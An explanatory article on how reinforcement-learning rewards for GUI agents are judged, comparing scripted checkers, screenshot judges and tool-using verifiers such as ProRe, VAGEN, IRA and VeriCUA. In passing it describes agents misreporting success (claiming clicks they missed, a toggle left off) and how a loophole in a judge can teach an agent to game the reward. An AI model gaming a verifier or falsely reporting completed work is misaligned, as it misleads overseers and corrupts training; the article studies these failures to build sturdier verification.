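# Rewards for GUI agents that combine programmatic state checks with model judges

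## How an attempt at a computer task becomes a reward

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer or phone by looking at the screen and clicking, typing or swiping. Some GUI agents can also run code. Reinforcement learning has become a central way of training them. The agent attempts a task several times, and training makes the behaviour behind the successful attempts more likely. This requires judging every attempt. A program can do so by inspecting files and settings, but someone has to write a separate program for each task. A second AI model can judge any task from screenshots, but much of what happens on a computer never appears on the screen. Hybrid verifiers combine programs and models to try to judge attempts reliably on far more tasks than people could write programs for.

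### Learning from outcomes

An episode is one attempt by the agent at one task, from the starting state to the moment it stops. On a desktop, it typically begins with a written instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset. Sometimes a program is already open, as in an example from the research organisation Epoch AI that starts with a slide deck open in LibreOffice Impress. Suppose the instruction is to export such a presentation to the Desktop as res.png, an example from *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and replies with an action. It opens a menu, chooses the export command, picks a format, types a name, selects a folder and confirms. The trajectory consists of the screenshots, the actions and any reasoning the agent writes. The final state is the condition of the machine at the end,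 including its files, settings and databases.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes the typical reward as 1 for completing the task and 0 at every step before that, over trajectories of 50 to 200 steps. An agent that chooses the wrong folder in the save dialog therefore gets the same reward at that step as one that chooses the right folder.

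A common algorithm for learning from such sparse rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the agent itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. The agent makes a group of attempts, each attempt *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ, and the algorithm computes an "advantage":

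*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token the model produced in attempt *i* then receives that same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely, within limits on how much the model may change at once.

Suppose the agent tries the export eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

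The reward is the only term in the formula that depends on whether the work got done. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage in GRPO depends entirely on an attempt's value relative to the other attempts in its group. If an attempt puts the image in the wrong folder but receives a 1, it counts as a success, and training reinforces all of its clicks, including the ones that chose the wrong folder. The agent therefore learns to do whatever earns a high reward. How close that comes to doing the task depends on the verifier, which is the program, model, or combination of the two that judges the attempt.

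### Checkers and judges

A checker is a program that inspects the final state and returns a verdict or score by fixed rules. Shi and colleagues write its reward as

*r*_script = *F*_T(*S*_env)

Here *S*_env is the state of the environment after the episode: files, configuration values, application states, the output of commands. *F*_T is a function written for task *T*. A judge is a language or vision-language model that decides whether the agent completed the task. Its reward is

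*r*_vlm = *G*_θ(*T*, *S*_traj)

where *G*_θ is a model with parameters θ, *T* is the instruction and *S*_traj is the visual record, which in this formulation means the first and last screenshots. (Other judges read more of the trajectory.)

As the notation shows, the task is built into the checker's function, so someone has to write a new function for each new task. The judge takes the task as an input, so one model can serve all of them. The two also use different evidence. The person who writes a checker reads the instruction, but the checker itself doesn't receive it as an input. A judge in this pure form does receive the instruction but has no access to the disk.

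For the export task, a checker could look for a file called res.png on the Desktop, open it as an image and compare it with a correct export. The judge gets a screenshot of a slide deck open in Impress before the episode and, quite possibly, a near-identical one after it. These screenshots may not show whether the image is on the Desktop or in the Documents folder, whether it shows the wrong slide, or whether the agent cancelled the dialog and produced no file. Hidden state is any part of the final state that the recorded screenshots don't show.

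Screenshots can be misleading as well as incomplete. In one case from Shi and colleagues, a command had correctly filled in a column of a spreadsheet file, but the open window had not refreshed, so a judge working from the screenshots rejected a successful episode.

It is hard to say how often judging an ordinary computer task depends on state that the screen doesn't show. Shi and colleagues assembled GUI-RewardBench, a set of 321 trajectories, to test verifiers. Of these, 192 come from tasks that require opening a generated file, 89 from tasks that depend on preferences or system settings, and only 40 from tasks where the visible interface is typically enough to judge the result. However, they built the set to emphasise evidence beyond the screenshot, so these proportions are weak evidence about ordinary use.

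Much of the research on these verifiers relies on two benchmarks with handwritten checkers. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs on an Ubuntu virtual machine, each with a script that scores the final state. XLANG's *OSWorld* site lists a corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified, from July 2025, and a successor, OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 tasks across 20 real apps on an emulated Android device. It randomizes the names, dates and other details of a task for each run, and its checkers mostly determine success from the device's files, databases and settings.

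In an OSWorld checker, a "getter" fetches the relevant piece of the final state, such as a modified file or the browser's cookies, and an evaluation function compares it with what the task requires. The benchmark needed 134 different evaluation functions. A graduate student took about two hours to write and examine the evaluation for one task, and nine students spent more than three months and roughly 1,800 hours on the whole benchmark. At two hours each, checkers for 10,000 training tasks would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's full-time work.

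A checker also can't automatically read everything on the machine. Xie and colleagues had to open debugging ports in Chrome and the VLC media player to read their state, and to decrypt account data in the Thunderbird mail program. Rawles and colleagues restricted AndroidWorld to apps that need no login and can store their data on the device. Exact checking is therefore easiest to demonstrate on software chosen partly because a program can read its state.

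Handwritten rules can also be wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that they judge poorly when a task is open-ended or has several valid solutions. A script that requires an exact pixel match for res.png would reject a good export at another resolution. Random task details make the rules harder to write, because the checking logic has to work for every value. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that AndroidWorld has no automated process for verifying, before evaluation, that every randomly generated configuration is feasible and coherent. When XLANG prepared OSWorld-Verified, a team of about ten spent roughly two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback on the original benchmark.

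### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts at the export and 40 of them put the right image on the Desktop. A judge accepts 35 attempts, of which 28 are real successes. The other seven are false positives, or failed attempts that the judge accepted, perhaps because the export dialog closed normally although the file went to another folder. The 12 real successes that the judge rejected are false negatives. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, here 28 of 35, or 80%. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepted, here 28 of 40, or 70%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 81%.

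Any one of these figures can make a verifier look better than it is. On GUI-RewardBench, Shi and colleagues measured 100% precision for the judge from WebRL, a system designed for web tasks, but the judge had accepted only one of the 321 episodes. Its recall was 0.6%, so it would have been nearly useless as a source of rewards on those tasks.

Verifier errors affect training through the GRPO formula. If the verifier also accepts one failure in the group of eight with two successes, all three accepted attempts get +1.29. Training then reinforces the failed attempt as strongly as the real successes, which would otherwise have received +1.73. If the verifier instead misses one of the two successes, that attempt drops from +1.73 to −0.38, and training pushes the agent away from something it did correctly.

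False positives do the most harm on hard tasks. If all eight attempts fail and the verifier accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1. A false negative on a hard task does less harm, because if the verifier rejects the only success in a group, all the rewards are zero and the agent learns nothing from that group.

These calculations assume that errors are independent. Scattered errors should partly cancel over many groups, but consistent ones accumulate. If a judge always accepts an Impress window with no dialog left open, the agent can get a reward more easily by closing the dialog than by exporting the file, and it will tend to learn to do so in training. A single precision figure doesn't show whether seven errors were unrelated or all came from the same loophole.

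All of these counts depend on a reference label, which is the verdict treated as correct about whether an episode succeeded. Shi and colleagues ran the task's own script after each verifier had finished and used the script's output as the reference label. This is a sensible choice, but any mistake in the script then causes a correct verdict by the judge to be counted as an error, or an error to be counted as correct.

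### Four ways to combine a program and a model

A verifier is hybrid if its verdict depends on both state read by a program and a model's judgement, or if a model wrote the checker. Hybrid designs differ in whether the model is used before or after the episode, what information it can access, and which component determines the final verdict.

| Arrangement | When the model acts | What the model may see | Who has the last word |
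|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that queries state | After the episode | The screenshots and whatever it looks up on the machine | The model |
| Generated checker | Before the episode | The task and its set-up, but not the attempt | The program |
| Combined verdicts | After the episode | Usually the trajectory, while a program reads the state | A fixed rule applied to both verdicts |
| Divided work | After the episode | The evidence for the tasks or criteria assigned to it | The program on some items, the model on others |

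A model that acts before the episode cannot know what the agent will do, so it can only write a procedure for judging the result. For res.png, it would write roughly the script a human would have written. Such a generated checker costs far less than two hours of a student's time and applies the same rules to every attempt. However, a single mistake in the checker affects all of them. If the model assumed the wrong Desktop path, all eight exports would fail, however good they are.

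If the model acts after the episode, it matters whether it is allowed to use the machine. A model with access can list the files on the Desktop, open res.png and look at it. Each such action, taken on the machine after the episode to gather evidence, is a probe. Shi and colleagues' Interactive Reward Agent is a verifier of this type. Because the model chooses its probes for the particular attempt, it can search elsewhere if it first looks in the wrong place. But it also decides what to look for and how to interpret what it finds, so a model that misreads the instruction may collect accurate evidence for the wrong question.

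The model may instead judge only the trajectory while a program checks the state. The two verdicts can differ, so the reward needs a way to combine them. One solution is a fixed rule, such as averaging the scores or accepting an attempt only if both verdicts are favourable. The rule can also make the program's check a gate that must pass before any other score counts. For example, if res.png is not on the Desktop, the attempt earns no reward, however the judge scored the screenshots. Requiring both verdicts to be favourable can remove false positives but never add them, though it also rejects every true success that either the program or the judge misses.

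The other solution is to have the program and the model evaluate different things. Suppose the instruction had been to make the title slide more attractive and then export it as res.png. A program can check whether the file exists, but no simple rule can determine whether the slide looks better, so the program checks the file and the model judges the design. Whole tasks can also be divided this way, with programs scoring the tasks that leave a trace they can read and a model scoring the rest. If the model wrongly approves the design, the error goes uncorrected because the program doesn't check the design.

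Real systems mix these arrangements. For instance, a model can write a checker that calls a judge for one criterion, and a judge with access to the machine can run a ready-made checker as one of its probes.

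## Judges that query the state of the machine

A judge that can open files and menus can check hidden state instead of guessing at it, but it must decide what to check and when it has seen enough. ProRe, VAGEN and the Interactive Reward Agent (IRA), published between September 2025 and July 2026, handle these decisions differently. In all three, a language model gives the final verdict, and none trains a model specifically for judging.

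### ProRe: a second agent goes to look

In *PRORE*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that general-purpose models reason well about what a task requires but often operate apps badly. In ProRe, a "reasoner", usually Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore only plans the check, and an "evaluator agent", which is itself a GUI agent, carries it out on the phone.

The reasoner reads the instruction, works out what should be true after a successful attempt, and turns that into a probing task of at most 20 words. If the instruction was to take a photo, the probing task is to find the newest photo in the gallery. If it was to move holiday_photos.jpg from the Podcasts folder to DCIM, the probing task is to check that the file is in DCIM and not in Podcasts. After the first agent stops, the evaluator agent takes over the phone and navigates to the relevant screen in no more steps than the first agent used.

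The evaluator agent then condenses both records into short claims and lists the steps that support each one. A claim from the trajectory might be that the agent moved the file, and a claim from the probe that the file now appears in DCIM. The reasoner discards any claim about the evaluator agent's own actions, such as an accidental save. It checks whether the remaining claims from the probe confirm, contradict or add to those from the trajectory, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

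In one episode, an agent had correctly moved a note called shy_king_copy.md to another folder. A judge working from the trajectory gave the wrong verdict after seeing a similarly named file, final_shy_king_copy.md, on the cluttered last screen. ProRe's evaluator agent opened the destination folder and found the note. This check took five steps, compared with eleven for the original attempt.

Cui and colleagues point out that the reasoner can write a probing task that makes no sense, because it sees neither the attempt nor the phone. One of Dai and colleagues' examples seems to have this problem. The instruction is to read transactions from a text file in Markor, a notes app, and log the reimbursable ones in an expense app. The probing task is to look for the logged transactions in a file in Markor, which would send the evaluator agent to the wrong app.

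### VAGEN: cheap evidence first

VAGEN, the system of Cui and colleagues, gives a single model both the trajectory and the machine. Before it starts, a language model rewrites the log of the attempt as one sentence per step. The summary keeps what was on the screen and what the agent did. It leaves out the agent's plans and explanations, because a weak agent's commentary contains many mistakes. The verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiments, then works through up to three stages:

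1. It reads the summary and looks at the final screenshot, without using any tools.
2. If that doesn't settle the matter, it calls up earlier screenshots from the steps that look most relevant.
3. If it is still unsure, it probes the machine. The prompt tells it to prefer shell commands and short Python programs, and to click through the interface only after those.

The verifier stops once it has enough evidence or has taken 30 steps. It returns success or failure and a confidence rating of low, medium or high.

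One OSWorld task was to switch on Do Not Disturb mode in Ubuntu. The agent tried to click the toggle, the menu vanished, and the agent reported success. The verifier couldn't tell from the screenshots before and after the click whether the toggle had moved. It took a new screenshot, which showed a software-update notification that the mode should have suppressed. It then opened the wrong menu before finding the right one, where the toggle was still off. After confirming this with several shell commands, it rejected the attempt with high confidence.

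On phones, VAGEN has no shell or Python tools, so all its probes go through the screen. Phones themselves don't impose this limit. Google's *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) can also query the databases where Android apps store their data.

### IRA: conditions before evidence

In IRA, designed by Shi and colleagues, the model first uses the instruction and the first and last screenshots to propose *N* conditions for success, such as that a certain file exists or a setting has a certain value. It then checks the conditions one by one. For each, it chooses a tool, reads the result and decides whether it needs to look further.

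The tools fall into three groups. System tools run shell commands, read files and fetch the accessibility tree, a structured list of the labels and values of the elements on the screen. Application tools read the contents of documents, spreadsheets and presentations. GUI tools click and type, and the prompt includes an instruction to use them only as a last resort.

A condition *i* gets the value *y*ᵢ = 1 if the model finds explicit evidence for it and 0 otherwise, so a condition that the model can't resolve counts as unmet. The reward is the average:

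*r*_IRA = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*_N) / *N*

For yes-or-no verdicts, IRA counts a score above 0.8 as success. The effect of this threshold depends on how many conditions the model wrote. With five or fewer, one unmet condition fails the attempt, because four out of five is exactly 0.8. With six, an attempt that misses one condition scores 0.83 and passes, even if that condition was the main point of the task.

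For example, one task required the agent to switch on the VLC media player's minimal interface and make sure the setting would survive a restart. The last screenshot showed VLC without its controls but couldn't show whether the setting would persist, and GPT-5.5 gave the attempt 0.75 from the screenshots alone. With IRA's tools, the same model first looked for the settings in a directory that didn't exist. It then looked up the correct home directory and read a settings file, which was inconclusive. Next, it tried to restart VLC but missed the close button three times. Finally, it searched a second settings file, found the line that makes VLC start in minimal view, and accepted the attempt.

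IRA can recover from a wrong path like this because it uses each result to choose the next step. It has no similar protection against a wrong condition, and most of its remaining errors come from conditions based on a misreading of the instruction.

### How often the verdicts are right

Shi and colleagues tested IRA on GUI-RewardBench, their set of 321 trajectories from two agents, UI-TARS-1.5 and EvoCUA-8B, attempting ten categories of Ubuntu desktop tasks. To build the set, they replayed 327 candidates three times each and dropped six whose final state was unstable. IRA with GPT-5.5 judged 86.9% of the trajectories correctly, compared with 78.8% for DistRL, the best of the four judges that saw only screenshots.

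A comparison between whole systems can mix up the effect of the method with the effect of the model behind it. The researchers therefore also ran each model twice, once with only the first and last screenshots and once as IRA:

| Model | Accuracy, screenshots only | Accuracy, IRA | Gain in points | Tokens, screenshots only | Tokens, IRA (median / mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5% | 86.9% | 8.4 | 3,050 | 14,900 / 59,500 |
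| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 85.4% | 9.1 | 3,110 | 23,800 / 120,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78.8% | 85.0% | 6.2 | 2,980 | 25,900 / about 139,100 |

The improvement over the screenshot judges is mostly in recall. DistRL accepted 9 failed attempts and rejected 59 successful ones. IRA with GPT-5.5 accepted 8 failed attempts and rejected 34 successful ones. The probes found many successes that were not visible on the screen, but hardly reduced false positives. False positives do the most harm on hard tasks, so the probes would help training there less than a gain of eight points suggests.

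The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the reference labels changed between runs. The benchmark's scripts counted 171 successes after the screenshot judges had finished and 152 after IRA with GPT-5.5. Shi and colleagues attribute such differences to the live environment, where replays can vary and a verifier's clicks can change what the script later reads. The net change of 19 labels is large compared with the difference of 26 correct verdicts between IRA and DistRL.

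In a smaller test, a language model generated 855 new tasks, an agent attempted 100 of them, and people judged the results. IRA agreed with the human judges on 94 of the 100 attempts. It accepted 23 of the 29 successful attempts and none of the 71 failures. IRA again looks cautious, although zero errors in 71 cases is compatible with a true false-positive rate of around 4%.

Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, running every judge on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On attempts by an agent that used the same model, VAGEN matched the human labels 92.9% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ProRe and 84.7% for the best judge without access to the machine. VAGEN had 94.0% precision and 95.2% recall, compared with 87.7% and 89.5% for the judge without access. Against the benchmark's own scripts, which wrongly reject some valid solutions, VAGEN's accuracy was 83.1% and ProRe's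 was 80.2%.

VAGEN was about as accurate (93.4%) on attempts by a much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. But its precision fell to 88.5%, so more than one in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed. Weak agents most need training, but they also produce more failures for a verifier to accept by mistake.

In the phone experiments of Dai and colleagues, ProRe averaged 93.7% accuracy in judging attempts by three agents, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that read only trajectories. In a pilot on 100 OSWorld tasks, it reached 92.0%, compared with 88.0% for the best alternatives. ProRe scored only 80.2% against scripts in the tests of Cui and colleagues, which shows how much such figures depend on the tasks and the agent. Shi and colleagues didn't test ProRe or VAGEN on their benchmark, so their results don't show whether IRA is better than either.

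### Tests by other teams

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, a different team from the one behind IRA, built a benchmark to measure what a judge gains from access to the environment. It has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories. Only 52 of the tasks, with 104 trajectories, involve a GUI, and the rest involve web searches, files or databases. The benchmark scores judges by F1, which combines precision and recall:

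F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Access to the machine's state raised the average F1 across all task groups from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The GUI tasks come from OSWorld's office programs. The researchers replayed each attempt to restore its final state and checked the script labels by hand. On average over the three programs, access raised F1 by 0.24 for GPT-5 mini and 0.14 for DeepSeek:

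| Program | Trajectories | GPT-5 mini, without → with access | DeepSeek-V3.2, without → with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 42 | 0.45 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.83 |
| Word | 24 | 0.48 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Excel | 38 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.70 → 0.80 |

These groups are small. For DeepSeek on Word, the 95% interval over three runs was 0.45 to 0.95 without access and 0.64 to 0.93 with it. The intervals overlap, so this comparison alone shows little. GPT-5 mini's gain on PowerPoint is much clearer because its two intervals are far apart.

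Access also reduced different kinds of error in different programs. On PowerPoint, GPT-5 mini rejected 67% of successful attempts without access and 29% with it, while the share of failures it accepted barely changed. On Excel, the share of failures it accepted fell from 37% to 9%. So the small effect on false positives in GUI-RewardBench doesn't hold for all judges that query the machine.

Access to the machine's state doesn't make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 on the whole benchmark without access, better than GPT-5 mini with it. A small model may not be able to use the access at all. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reran VAGEN with a 4-billion-parameter model on 414 OSWorld attempts in *VeriCUA*, which is unrelated to Google's system of the same name. VAGEN's verdicts agreed with the benchmark's scripts 65.3% of the time. ZeroGUI, a judge that reads only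 screenshots, reached 71.5% with the same model, though it had the advantage of a majority vote over four verdicts. In Cui and colleagues' own tests, replacing Claude with Gemini 3 Flash or Doubao-Seed-1.8 lowered VAGEN's score by only one or two points.

### Which tools make the difference

VAGEN's accuracy depended more on operating the GUI than on the shell, even though shell commands read hidden state directly. Cui and colleagues removed tools and measured accuracy against the benchmark's scripts. Without the shell and Python, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%, or about four verdicts out of 361. Without the ability to operate the GUI, it fell to 79.4%, or about thirteen verdicts. With no access to the machine at all, it was 78.5%, close to that of the best judge that worked only from the trajectory. The pattern was the same for the weaker agent's attempts.

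A likely reason is that the GUI can replace the shell more easily than the reverse. A verifier without a shell can still open a file in its application or find a setting in a menu, but this takes more work. Without the shell and Python, VAGEN took in 18.7 screenshots per verdict, up from 11.9. So the code tools mainly made verification more efficient. Removing the tool for viewing older screenshots lowered accuracy to 80.5%, and the verifier used more steps and images to find the evidence in other ways.

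In IRA, by contrast, shell commands made up 83% of GPT-5.5's tool calls and GUI actions only 6%. GPT-5.5 made 2.3 calls per task, while Qwen3.6 made 7.3, half of them GUI actions. The benchmark may partly explain the heavy use of shell commands, since most tasks in GUI-RewardBench depend on files or settings that a command can read. The prompt also discourages GUI actions.

Shi and colleagues also tested judges that could use the GUI but had neither the other tools nor IRA's procedure of writing conditions first. Both GPT models gained precision and recall over their screenshot-only versions. Qwen3.6 gained precision, but its recall dropped sharply. The researchers think a weaker model gets lost in the interface, fails to find the evidence and therefore judges the attempt a failure. The full IRA reversed the drop, but it adds both the code tools and the written conditions, so the experiment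 can't show which was responsible.

The same thing happened in ProRe when the planning was poor. Without probing, false positives made up 7.7% of all verdicts and false negatives 3.4%. When Dai and colleagues added an evaluator agent but gave it only a generic question about the key states to verify, false positives fell to 2.6% but false negatives rose to 7.9%, so accuracy hardly changed (88.8% before and 89.5% after). Accuracy rose to 91.4% when the reasoner planned the probing task, to 93.1% with the comparison of claims, and to 94.8% with repeated rounds of probing. These percentages fit a set of about 116 episodes, so the last improvement amounts to two verdicts.

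The evaluator agent also has to be good, because probing with a poor one can give worse results than not probing. ProRe reached 88.8% without probing and 93.1% with V-Droid, a model trained to operate phones, as the evaluator agent. It reached only 86.2% with UI-TARS-72B and 85.7% with Qwen3-VL-4B.

Of these experiments, only VAGEN's isolates what code access adds to a strong model that already operates the GUI well, and the model did slightly worse without it. Google's VeriCUA offers some evidence that code access also helps in another way. Its verifier may abstain, and Sun and colleagues found that code-based reads let it decide more cases without accepting more failures.

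### What a verdict costs

With GPT-5.5, a verdict from two screenshots takes about 3,000 tokens. IRA uses a median of 14,900 tokens, about five times as many, and a mean of 59,500, almost twenty times as many. The gap between median and mean implies that a minority of long investigations uses much of the token total.

The mean number of tokens per verdict matters more for training, because reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every attempt. For 10,000 tasks with eight attempts each, screenshot verdicts would take about 0.24 billion tokens and IRA about 4.8 billion. Shi et al. and Cui et al. nevertheless used their verifiers to train agents.

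VAGEN's early stopping reduces some of this overhead. It used 11.9 screenshots and wrote 1,218 tokens per verdict, compared with 24.2 and 1,923 for ProRe. ZeroGUI, which can't probe, used 14.1 screenshots, more than VAGEN, because it reads them in bulk instead of selecting them. It answers immediately, whereas VAGEN takes about 17 steps. These figures exclude input text, so they aren't comparable with IRA's token counts.

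ProRe costs about $0.063 per verdict, compared with $0.010 to $0.017 for judges that only read trajectories. Dai and colleagues argue that the extra accuracy offsets the higher price, because a verifier that misses fewer successes needs fewer attempts to collect the same number. Assuming an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and costs about $0.92 per attempt, they estimate that collecting 1,000 correctly identified successes costs $1,749 with ProRe and $1,767 with the best trajectory judge.

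The saving is only 1%, and it disappears if an attempt costs less than about $0.78. The calculation also uses overall accuracy as the probability of recognising a success, when it should use recall. On the other hand, it leaves out the cost of false positives. A verifier that keeps failed attempts out of the training data could be worth the money even if it saved nothing on attempts.

### When checking is easier than doing

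These designs assume that a model can check a result more reliably than it can produce one. In an example from Cui and colleagues, an agent buying a book must open the shop, search, place an order and pay, while the verifier only has to find the book on the order page. The verifier can also go back after a mistake, whereas a mistake while buying may leave the wrong item in the order.

Dai and colleagues compared the difficulty of probing tasks and original tasks by giving V-Droid both on three phone benchmarks. On AndroidWorld, it completed 66.7% of the probing tasks and 53.6% of the original ones, and needed 6.2 steps instead of 14.7. On AndroidLab, it completed 65.9% and 27.5%. Probing was easier on all three benchmarks, but about a third of the probes still failed. ProRe's accuracy can exceed its probes' success rate because the trajectory often contains enough evidence on its own.

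In VAGEN's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks as an agent and correctly judged 83.1% of those attempts as a verifier. The gap between the two figures is a poor measure of how much easier verification is than doing the tasks, because a verdict has only two possible values and a judge that accepted every attempt would have been right 55.9% of the time.

Checking loses much of its advantage when the verifier has to work out the right answer itself. One of ProRe's tasks is to click a button on a web page five times, remember the numbers that appear, and enter their product in a form. The probing task is to read the value in the form, which is easy, but the verifier can only tell whether that value is correct by finding the five numbers and multiplying them.

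*AJ-Bench* has a more extreme case among its file tasks, where an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network's code. The correct fix was to change the dimensions of one layer, but the agent changed something else. The judge read the whole file and analysed the agent's edit at length, but never checked the faulty layer. To reject the attempt for the right reason, the judge would have had to find the bug, which was what the agent had been asked to do.

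Some results also can't be judged from the final state alone. Another ProRe task is to delete duplicate entries from an expense app while keeping one copy of each. The probing task is to verify that the list contains no duplicates, so an agent that deleted every expense would pass. To catch this error, the verifier needs the original list, which the trajectory may show but a probe of the final state can't recover.

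Even when the evidence is available, the model can misread it. Shi, Wang and colleagues classified the errors that DeepSeek-V3.2 made with access to the environment and found that, on the three office programs, 60% to 67% came from misinterpreting what a tool had returned. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini's overall F1 was 0.72 at low reasoning effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high.

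The amount of checking can also depend on the verdict. To confirm that Chrome would no longer open an unwanted website at startup, IRA checked the browser's preferences, its policy directories and the desktop launchers, then searched the configuration files for the site's name. It could have rejected the attempt after finding a single leftover entry.

A judge can miss a quick way to reach a verdict. Wang and colleagues describe a task that required notes on every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict, although one slide without notes would have been enough to show that the task had failed. In their tests, untrained judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 all agreed with the reference labels about 68% to 70% of the time, averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks. Larger models did better on desktop tasks, where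 GPT-5.4 reached 81.9% and the small model 73.7%. But on phone tasks GPT-5.4 did worse than the small model, with 64.0% against 73.5%.

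## Rules for what counts as evidence, and learning what to check

Agents often report success too readily. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use (2026)* describes agents that report clicking a button they missed, or entering a value in one spreadsheet cell when they edited another. A judge that relies on such reports repeats the error, even if it has tools that would expose it. The judge can also use those tools to check the wrong thing.

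The simplest remedy is to instruct the judge to treat the agent's claims as unverified until it has checked them. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a paper on confirmation bias in judges with tools, includes a judge prompt that does this. But this only works if the model follows the instruction. Two systems published in October 2026, both called VeriCUA, go beyond instructions. Google's VeriCUA uses fixed rules to decide which observations can support a verdict. Wang et al.'s VeriCUA trains the judge to choose useful checks and to stop at the right time.

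### Requirements that fit the application

Google's VeriCUA starts after the agent has stopped. Its model first inspects the machine. On a phone, it lists the installed apps and their folders and looks at how their databases are organised. It then turns the instruction into a list of requirements and marks each one hard or soft. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every hard requirement. Soft requirements are extra checks and can't make up for a failed hard one.

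Inspecting an app first reduces guesswork about where it keeps its data. But if the verifier finds that the app usually stores photos in one folder, it might start to require that folder. Sun, Yu and colleagues therefore allow a hard requirement only if it follows from the instruction. The verifier uses what it learns about the app only to decide where to look.

The prompt also requires the model to take quantities literally. In one episode, the agent was asked to record one video but recorded three. A screenshot judge and a generated checker both accepted the attempt, but Google's VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media records and rejected it. To count new items, the verifier compares the app's storage with a copy saved before the episode. This comparison would also catch the agent from the earlier expense example, which deletes every entry instead of only the duplicates.

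The model then writes two small checkers for each hard requirement, using different parts of the machine's state if possible. Each checker consists of a few reads, such as opening a file or querying a database, and a condition that the results must satisfy. Ordinary software does the reads and tests the condition, but a separate model call decides conditions that need judgement, such as what a picture shows. The main difference from the generated checkers described earlier is that the model writes these after the episode, when it has already seen how this machine stores its data.

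### What an observation can prove

The software labels each observation by the tool that produced it, so the model can't make weak evidence count as stronger by rewording it. *Attested* evidence comes from observing the task's state, for example by reading a file. *Asserted* evidence records what the agent intended or claimed. A second label separates *persistent* state, such as files and databases, from *volatile* state, such as the current screen.

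Sun, Yu and colleagues use the saving of a note as an example. Suppose the instruction is to save a note called Groceries with the text "buy milk". Three observations could suggest that the agent did so:

| Observation | Label | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that it saved the note | Asserted | Nothing on its own, but it suggests where to look |
| A new screenshot shows "buy milk" in the editor | Attested, volatile | The text is on the screen, though possibly unsaved |
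| A file called Groceries contains "buy milk" | Attested, persistent | The note exists and has the right text |

The verifier first finds the folder where the app keeps its notes. It then writes two hard requirements: a new note called Groceries exists, and the note contains the right text. The folder isn't a requirement, because the instruction doesn't mention one.

Fixed rules then turn the observations into a status for each requirement. A requirement becomes MET if one persistent, attested observation supports it, becomes UNMET if two separate probes both contradict it, and otherwise stays UNKNOWN. The attempt succeeds if every hard requirement is MET and fails if any is UNMET. In all other cases, the verifier abstains.

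If the file is in the folder and contains the right text, both requirements are MET. If the file is missing, the verifier needs a second piece of evidence against the attempt, perhaps from the app's own index of notes. Requiring more evidence of failure than of success makes sense here, because a missing file may only mean that the verifier looked in the wrong place. If the app encrypts its notes and the verifier can't read them, it abstains, even if the editor shows the text and the agent reports success.

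These rules govern where evidence comes from, but a model still writes the requirements and interprets what the tools return.

### Fewer false positives, more abstentions

Sun, Yu and colleagues compared their verifier with two simpler ones on AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific desktop software. The first was a judge that saw only the instruction and the last screenshot. The second was a generated checker, a single script that the model wrote for each task without first inspecting the app. All three verifiers used Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmarks' own scripts provided the reference labels.

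| Benchmark | Verifier | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Recall | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Screenshot judge | 78.4% | 14.6% | 69.7% | 100% |
| | Generated checker | 82.4% | 19.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| | Google's VeriCUA | 90.5% | 7.3% | 87.9% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Screenshot judge | 73.4% | 27.9% | 75.0% | 100% |
| | Generated checker | 75.9% | 25.9% | 78.1% | 100% |
| | Google's VeriCUA | 79.5% | 13.9% | 71.3% | 78% |
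| ScienceBoard | Screenshot judge | 71.6% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| | Generated checker | 76.9% | 21.7% | 72.5% | 100% |
| | Google's VeriCUA | 86.4% | 5.4% | 60.0% | 70% |

The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that a verifier accepts. For AndroidWorld, the table gives rates recalculated from the other results, because the published rates of 15.4%, 16.9% and 7.7% are inconsistent with them. Google's VeriCUA at least halved the screenshot judge's rate on every benchmark. On OSWorld, it accepted 28 attempts marked as failed, but the benchmark's script may have marked about 18 of those incorrectly.

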